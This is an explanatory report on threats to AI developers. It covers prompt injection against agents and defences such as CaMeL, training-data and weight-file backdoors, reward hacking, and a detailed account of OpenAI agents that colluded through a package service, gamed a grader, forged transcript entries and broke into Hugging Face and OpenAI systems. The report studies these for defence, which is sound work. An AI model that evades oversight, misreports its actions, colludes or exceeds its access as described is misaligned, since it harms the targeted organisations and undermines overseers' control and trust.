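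*Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had an AI agent sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent install an attacker's software.

This agent appeared to lack property [B], because it had no access to the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline's product. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that built the nightly releases, and that process had the passwords. Software planted in the store could steal them. Khan reported the flaw, but Cline was slow to act, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the product. Willison notes that the attacker only made it install an extra program, an open-source AI assistant, and could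 have done much worse.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, has made the same objection more generally. Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that research had already shown attacks that work when only two of the properties are present, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Fogel thinks both rules help limit damage but are not complete defences, and Meta says much the same about its own rule.

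The rule's fallback, human approval, has problems too. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them for permission to act. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic had a reason to publicise this result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative that it said would have blocked 89 percent of these actions. The result is still believable, because people who approve dozens of requests in an afternoon can start clicking "OK" out of habit. A person who approves a few important actions a day may do better.

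### Defences by design

Developers can try to make a model harder to fool, or they can limit what happens when someone fools it. For a long time, the first approach did badly against persistent attackers. In October 2025, 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks to each one. Willison reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. Newer models have done far better in some tests, including one commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 attempts failed.

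The second approach, defence by design, doesn't depend on how well the model resists hijacking. Its simplest version is Willison's dual-model pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Bob. The privileged model sees only this request and plans the steps (find the notes, have them summarised, send the result to Bob). The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary but has no tools. An instruction planted in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent send anything to anyone else.

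This leaves a gap. If the plan includes looking up Bob's address in the notes, the attacker can plant a different address there, and the agent will carry out the right step with the wrong data. CaMeL, a system published by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich in 2025, is designed to close the gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
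2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which allows or denies the call.

In the example, a policy could block the email because the address came from the notes rather than from the user, or because the recipient is not authorized to read the notes.

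*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. An agent with this guarantee can only take steps in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. This holds however cleverly an attacker words the text, because the model that makes the plan never receives it. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent's reports are true, so a CaMeL agent could still deliver a summary that an attacker had falsified.

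The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL but without additional policies. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator and database agent followed their original plans, but the orchestrator's request to the notification agent included the summary with the planted instruction in it. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the instruction as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

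Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they developed for such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Using CaMeL on each agent therefore leaves a real vulnerability, though it stopped nearly all attacks in this test.

The agent is less flexible because it has to plan before it reads. That works for a request like the one about Bob. It works much less well for debugging, where a programmer chooses each step based on what the last one revealed, and it rules out requests such as "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without any, partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. They did find that the loss of usefulness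 from this strictest defence tends to shrink as models become more capable and is modest for the strongest, though this may not hold in everyday use.

Several other defenses are related to CaMeL. According to *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also label the data that passes through an agent, Progent lets developers program the agent's privileges, and IsolateGPT runs each untrusted extension separately.

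Hardly anyone uses these designs outside research. According to the Sophos article in SC Media, no mainstream agent product had adopted the dual-model pattern or CaMeL as of August 2026. Its examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. Most products include some kind of sandbox, but many leave it off by default.

Anthropic protects Claude Code differently. Since August 2026, most subscribers' sessions have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model judges each action before the agent carries it out. Willison prefers a sandbox because an AI judge can be wrong. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80 percent of the time. It used disguised files in a downloaded archive rather than a planted instruction, so it wasn't strictly prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program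 and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

### Demonstrations and losses

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against so many products that another success is no longer surprising. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot. The best-known attack is probably EchoLeak, which became public that month. An outsider could have used it to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many companies relied on, by sending an email that the victim didn't even have to click. But researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, as most of the companies on Willison's list did with theirs.

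For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google researchers looked for real prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Google's Gemini model sort the results, and checked those by hand. Most of the initial hits were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, requests for AI agents to stay away, and attempts to get assistants to promote a business. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files from the user's computer, but the researchers found little sophistication in any of them.

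The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and skill. The search could find only familiar wording on public pages. It missed most social media and all private email, where an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to plant an instruction.

OWASP's June 2026 review of agent security is more alarming. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, but a year later nearly every category had published flaws, vendor warnings and breach reports. OWASP linked prompt injection to six of its ten main risks for agents. Coding agents accounted for 28 of the 53 projects it tracked, and Claude Code alone had 22 security advisories. An advisory announces a flaw but doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it, and a product may have more advisories than a less secure one because it is examined more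 closely.

Real attackers have had some successes. They reached the public through an unauthorised release of Cline's product and through postmark-mcp. Hackers also took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to new email addresses. Willison doubts that this counts as prompt injection, since nobody hid anything. It is still a case of a confused deputy, because the bot used its power over accounts for people who had no right to it.

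These losses are small relative to the attention prompt injection gets. In September 2025 Willison remarked that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, and eleven months later the Sophos article still reported no known large-scale catastrophe. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection wouldn't make its top ten if the ranking depended on recorded incidents alone. It argues that security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the record would look the same if practitioners overrated the threat. Victims may also not notice attacks, because an agent that leaks a file uses its own valid password and may still give the user a good answer. The incident record is therefore a poor guide to how often these attacks succeed, though a very costly attack would have been hard to hide.

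### A way into an AI developer

For an AI developer, the greater danger is what a hijacked agent can reach. Coding agents read bug reports, documentation and software packages written by strangers, and research agents read papers and web pages. These agents may also be able to change the company's code or start jobs on its training clusters. A member of the Claude Code team said in the summer of 2026 that "almost every single person" at Anthropic uses auto mode. This means an AI model, rather than a person, approves much of what the company's coding agents do. A stolen password adds to the danger because it looks legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent has permission to take.

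Meta illustrates how the Rule of Two applies to such agents with a hypothetical internal coding agent. The agent can access and change production systems, so under the rule it must not read untrusted material, and the company filters everything it reads by author. This is workable for an agent that maintains the company's own code, but a research agent that could read only what colleagues had written would miss most of the work in its field.

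Hijacking can be the first step of a theft. PromptArmor demonstrated this in November 2025 with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page disguised as a technical guide contained instructions in letters one pixel high. These instructions made the agent collect pieces of the user's code and the passwords to the user's cloud account, then send them out in a web address. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the file with the passwords, so the model read it through the command line.

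A web address holds far too little text to carry model weights, but it can easily carry a research insight or a password that lets the attacker return for something larger.

Hijacking an agent can also be the first step of tampering. Cline's attacker started with the title of a bug report and ended with a tampered release that customers installed. An AI developer has similar chains of automated steps between its code and its finished models, and an agent that can edit a training script or a data filter is already part of one.

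The attacker may be another AI agent. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute was testing agents' hacking skills when one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, mistook a public software project for part of its task. It posted a false bug report containing a hidden instruction for any coding agents that worked on the project. As far as the institute knows, the attempt did no harm. The incident shows that a capable model can come up with prompt injection by itself and use it against other agents.

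RAND treated most prompt injection as an unlikely step towards stealing weights. That was reasonable in 2024, when most models could only answer questions, but it is less so now that agents do much of the work at the companies that train them. If a developer kept every agent that reads outside material away from its weights, research secrets and release process, and from temporary files shared with agents that can reach them, hijacking would mainly be a problem for its customers. A developer that cannot rule out such a connection has to treat any web page its agents might read as a possible way for attackers to get in, and there is then a good case for ranking hijacking first.

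## The case that tampering with models and their training matters most

People who put tampering first argue that it is worse than theft because the developer keeps trusting a model it shouldn't, and the harm can grow for years before anyone has a reason to look for it. Successful tampering leaves a hidden fault in a model that still passes the developer's tests, is released to customers and helps build the next model. Theft doesn't change the developer's own copy, so the developer can still trust it.

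A corrupted model can also corrupt later ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mention in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. A corrupted model doing this work could write flawed training code, or it might pass on a trait through data that looks harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) builds on the discovery of subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This only works if both start from the same base model, so a new model trained from scratch should escape it, though flawed code could affect any model.

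Tampering also weakens the defences against hijacking. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions, but its protection depends on that model being sound. Something in the user's own request, such as a file name, could trigger a backdoor in the planning model.

### Hidden loyalties

The most frightening possibility is a model that secretly serves one party while appearing to serve everyone. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use such models to seize power. Controlling part of a country's forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. If armed forces come to depend on AI systems, whoever secretly controls those systems would not need to win over the soldiers.

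On this account, the attacker could be the developer's own chief executive, who could use the company's AI research and hacking capabilities to instil a loyalty in its models that nobody else can detect. Locks and passwords do little to stop the person who controls them. Davidson and co-authors are writing about political power and don't rank tampering against theft or hijacking. Their scenario requires two things that nobody has demonstrated: AI systems with enough control over armed forces to determine whether a coup succeeds, and a complex loyalty that stays hidden under determined inspection.

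A commercial model has shown a much milder bias, apparently without anyone planning it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The bias showed up only when someone compared answers to versions of the question that named different companies.

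### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model predicts its training text better. Suppose a few hundred documents contain a rare string of characters followed by nonsense. The model can predict those documents better by learning that nonsense follows the string. Hardly any other document contains the string, so this doesn't conflict with anything else the model learns, and the model's other behaviour stays much the same.

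Ordinary testing misses the backdoor for the same reason. Testers may ask a model a hundred thousand questions and see only normal answers, because none of the questions contains the trigger. They can't try every string, and the trigger might instead be a date or the name of the company whose files an agent is editing. Good test results are therefore very weak evidence that there is no backdoor, even though they are sound evidence about everyday behaviour.

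### Web data

The public web is the easiest place to tamper, because anyone can publish there and developers collect much of what they find. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an apparent attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing sites associated with the network. But chatbots can also find pages through live search, so the citations don't prove that the propaganda got into any model's training.

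Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because the largest models train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

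The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The backdoored models wrote normally until they saw the trigger, then produced gibberish. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

However, gibberish is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and the study stopped before post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

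*新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and hid instructions in ordinary-looking training documents, such as the notes that programmers attach to code changes. The resulting backdoor survived when they then used entirely clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. It was meant to make an agent produce a command that would run a remote script when a file path contained the word "anthropic". The largest model did so in 92.7 percent of tests, and it never produced the command in response to ordinary requests.

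The 92.7 percent figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command. A chance of about 8 percent per response would be enough to produce it. At that rate, an attacker could still succeed often against a target that runs agents all day.

The attack also required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text, about 600 times the share that worked on Souly and colleagues' largest model. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous command that survives post-training. But an attacker may be able to poison 0.1 percent. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right times could poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used public training set.

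### Purchased, generated and fine-tuning data

Developers buy some training data from contractors and generate some with AI models. Much of this data goes into fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. An attacker has fewer ways to tamper with this data than with text on the open web, but each example has more influence on the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

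Poisoned data or models can come from inside the company or from a supplier. Anthropic has studied how a malicious insider could poison the data used to train a safety classifier, so that it lets through any dangerous request that contains a trigger. In *Trained to betray*, a post about coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that datasets or partly trained models from outside can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

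One defence is to screen the data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to one Anthropic uses in production. They instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misbehave, and they let Claude practise against the screen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), a dataset could have up to 5,000 examples and failed if the screen flagged more than 10 percent of them or more than 100 in total.

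Several Claude agents worked in parallel, sharing a log of earlier attempts, and produced thousands of datasets. Given enough attempts, they succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. One dataset consisted of questions and answers about a school of natural beekeeping, where the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. After training on it, the small model called a safety monitor a thought-surveillance device and said it would not turn the monitor on. The highest-scoring dataset was a set of monologues by people in ordinary jobs, such as a cinema projectionist, who control small details that nobody notices. In one test, the model trained on these monologues copied its weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance.

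A screen that judges examples one at a time is unlikely to catch this, because each example is a decent answer to a reasonable question and the harm comes from what thousands of them have in common. But the test favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the screen, and its data didn't have to resemble anything a developer would train on. An outside supplier would normally have to guess how the screen works, and a batch of 5,000 beekeeping answers might make a human reviewer suspicious.

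### When clean data makes poison stronger

A cautious developer might test a suspicious batch of training data by training a small model on it and checking how the model behaves. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss a harmful batch. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the normal model to the training data, written for other users or for no named user, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

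The effect also appeared in settings with no teacher model.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers Michael in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Talks to Michael like someone from the 19th century, after learning outdated bird names | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers when told that only passing the grading script matters | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
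| Reads other digits as 7 when a white patch is present | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. All of them involve both number lists and Michael, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the hidden trait, and by default it links the trait to the lists. Clean lists without Michael rule that out, which leaves Michael. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the fraction L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

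L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 percent, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at about 3 percent.

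The formula gets the overall pattern right but misses some results. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which the formula can't explain. Unrelated data also had some effect in the misalignment experiment.

These results conflict less with those of Souly and colleagues than they seem to. Ordinary web text contains many examples without the trigger, and the Llama experiment paired every poisoned request with a clean one that the model refused. The training data therefore probably included the contrast between examples with and without the trigger from the start, so adding more clean data changed little.

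Clean data can also weaken a backdoor if it contains the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests this on inoculation prompts. Developers add these prompts during training to request bad behaviour explicitly, hoping that the model will not show it without them. Replacing some of the bad responses under such a prompt with good ones reduced the bad behaviour in every setup. However, the developer knew the trigger because they had written the prompt, whereas an attacker would keep the trigger secret.

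### Reward and grading code

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program grades the results, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high marks. Someone who changed the grading program could change what the model learns without altering its training data.

The best evidence about this comes from graders that were bad by accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader visible. These grading cues worked like a backdoor trigger, though nobody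 had planted one. The damage can also spread beyond graded tasks. Evans told 80,000 Hours that another Anthropic model, after learning to cheat on coding tasks, tried to sabotage real safety-research code.

Reviewers can't be relied on to notice altered research code. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, which means that, given one sabotaged codebase and one honest one, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5. People working with AI help did slightly worse than the best auditor. An auditor this accurate is useful for deciding which code to check first, but not for certifying code as safe.

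### Software dependencies and the LiteLLM compromise

Training code relies on hundreds of software packages written by strangers. LiteLLM, a package popular with AI programmers, lets a program send requests to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code appears designed to search the user's computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then send them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

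LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its automated release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and reportedly used credentials stolen through it to gain access to LiteLLM's releases. They uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI. No malicious code reached the main copy of the source, so even a careful reading of it would not have revealed the attack.

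The attack was discovered partly because the attackers made a mistake. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the malware in the second version kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, which investigated and reported it. Better-written malware might have gone undetected for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's timeline puts FutureSearch's discovery more than an hour after the first upload and PyPI's block three hours after it. LiteLLM's advice to check for infection also covers anyone who installed the package without specifying a version during a period of more than five hours that day. The longer estimate looks more plausible.

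Press reports also disagree about whether an autonomous bot took part in the attack, and LiteLLM's account doesn't mention one. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of simpler bots flooded the public discussion of the incident with spam.

The attackers stole passwords, and nothing suggests that they altered a model. The case matters here because packages like LiteLLM run on AI developers' computers, and a cloud key stolen from such a computer might let an attacker change training data or replace a weights file. Many people installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because another tool they used, such as an agent framework, depended on it. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made installation) were unaffected because the image specified the exact version of every package instead of fetching the newest.

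### The weights file

An attacker who can write to a finished model's file doesn't have to poison any training. In November 2026 Microsoft Research described a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor by editing about ten neurons, the small units of which a model consists. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the method in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026):

1. The attacker looks for neurons that almost never respond to ordinary requests.
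2. Using about 50 examples, the attacker trains a simple classifier to recognise the trigger from the model's internal activity.
3. The attacker rewires one of the idle neurons to detect the trigger and force a particular token into the model's output.
4. Several such neurons in a row spell out a longer command.

In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent worked normally until 2027 and then issued a command to download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs permission to change the file, but no more computing power than it takes to run the model. RAND's cap on outgoing data would slow a thief copying terabytes but would not stop a small edit.

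This is also the easiest kind of tampering to catch, if the developer has kept a trustworthy copy of the original. Comparing the two files reveals any change, and a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if the file changes, makes the check quick. Without the original, Microsoft suggests having AI agents look for neurons with unusual weights. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, objected that Microsoft gave no detection or false-alarm rates for such audits. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would catch an attacker who had designed around it. Microsoft has not seen this kind of tampering in a real attack.

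A signature doesn't protect against a backdoor that came from poisoned data, because the backdoor was already in the model when the developer signed the file, and no clean version of that model ever existed.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model trained from scratch in these poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and would fill about 26 gigabytes, whereas a frontier model fills terabytes. Experiments on small models can show that an attack is possible and how it works. They can also show a trend if the result holds across a wide range of sizes, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. They can't show that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model a hundred times larger, or that a backdoor would survive such a model's much longer post-training.

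The Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic researchers found that their larger models were easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Larger models learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. One of the fine-tuning results has also been tested on a model closer to the frontier. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that Anthropic reproduced the misalignment from Claude's fictional datasets in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

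Frontier developers have some protections that these experiments left out. They filter and deduplicate web text, which could remove some of the poisoned documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also covers monitoring of training data and checks on training environments. How well such measures would work against a patient attacker is unknown.

### Finding a backdoor

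Researchers have tried to find tampering by examining the data, the model's behaviour and its internal activity. For data, Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, compares how strongly each training example influences the model's outputs before and after reversing the text's sentiment. This picks out suspicious examples without knowing the trigger. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether harmful outputs can be traced to the training examples that caused them, by comparing the changes each would make to the model's weights. This could help an investigation after an incident, but it requires a harmful output, which an investigator who has never seen the backdoor at work won't have.

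Testing a model's behaviour works well when the model makes little effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues gave a human auditor, working with an automated agent, three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas a competent attacker would try to build a model that behaves perfectly during an audit.

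Looking inside the model might get around this, since a backdoor must leave some trace in the weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on an earlier method for detecting backdoored models worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but defenders can use it only if they have already found the backdoor's trigger.

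There is no well-known case of an attacker corrupting a frontier model, but this is weaker reassurance than it would be for most crimes, because the victims of a good backdoor would not notice it. A better reason to doubt that tampering matters most is that it is a slow and uncertain way to get most of what attackers want. Someone who wants an agent to run one command can plant an instruction in a web page today. Someone who poisons the web has to wait for a developer to collect the page, train on it and release the model, and may never learn whether the attack worked. The attackers most likely to accept that delay and uncertainty are states preparing for a future conflict and insiders who can skip the early steps. A developer that fears these attackers most has good reason to put tampering first.

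## The case that the developer's own AI agents are the main threat

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments for its developer is in a position like that of a human insider. It already has working passwords, so it doesn't need to break in. It learns how the company's systems fit together by using them, and thousands of copies of it can run at once.

A malicious employee usually wants something like money or revenge and risks prison, but an agent can do similar damage just by trying to finish its task, with nobody outside directing it. OpenAI gives a mild example involving a model that its own staff used. When OpenAI replayed some jobs in which the model had overstepped, something the model needed had disappeared, and the model searched other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, for no good reason. OpenAI rated this low in severity, which seems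 fair, but a security team would want an explanation from a contractor who did the same.

The best evidence for ranking agents as the main threat comes from July 2026, when agents attacked outside organisations during tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents could install software packages from a shared internal service. In May, during training, some agents that were stuck began leaving notes there for one another. One wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", according to OpenAI. The agents didn't have to hack the service to do this, because they used a login that OpenAI had given them. By late June, agents had taken administrator control of the service.

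A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaw and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents still didn't realise that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

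In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

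METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in the package service. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by 13 July its roughly 1,200 users had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They gave themselves names, handed out assignments and made rules to avoid interfering with each other. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to give up on their own tasks and run risky experiments for the group.

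The agents were trying to get a passing grade. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. They held back because they had inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that a grader would read their transcripts (the records of what they had done) and fail any agent that got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such grader, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

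The agents hoped that files on Hugging Face held clues to how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

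OpenAI reports that the roughly 700 attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It made the connection four days later.

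### What METR could not establish

OpenAI says the agents chose Hugging Face to steal solutions, while METR thinks they cared more about understanding the grader. In either case they were cheating on a test, and METR found that they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI also limited them to seven questions, and nearly all of their data came from a single week. They did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

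Agents had also found a way to falsify parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed contained false entries. All the false entries METR noticed were obvious small tests, but skilful forgeries would have been harder to notice.

Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

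Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and could remove passages from it. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report is fairly solid on what the agents did, because most of their messages survive. It is weaker on why they did it, because it relies on what the agents wrote and on an AI model to select from those writings.

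OpenAI has since partly explained how the behaviour arose. It reviewed old training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, partly because this sometimes earned them rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Nobody had tampered with the training, so the fault lay in what the company had chosen to reward.

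### The July 19 episode on OpenAI's research computers

Agents attacked OpenAI itself as well as Hugging Face, an outside target. As early as 9 July, one planted a doctored copy of a trusted program in the package service to try to get its test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the copy.

On 19 July, agents took control of the computer running their sandbox, then moved to connected systems. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. The agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines and login tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

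This finally set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the whole incident. During the cleanup, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

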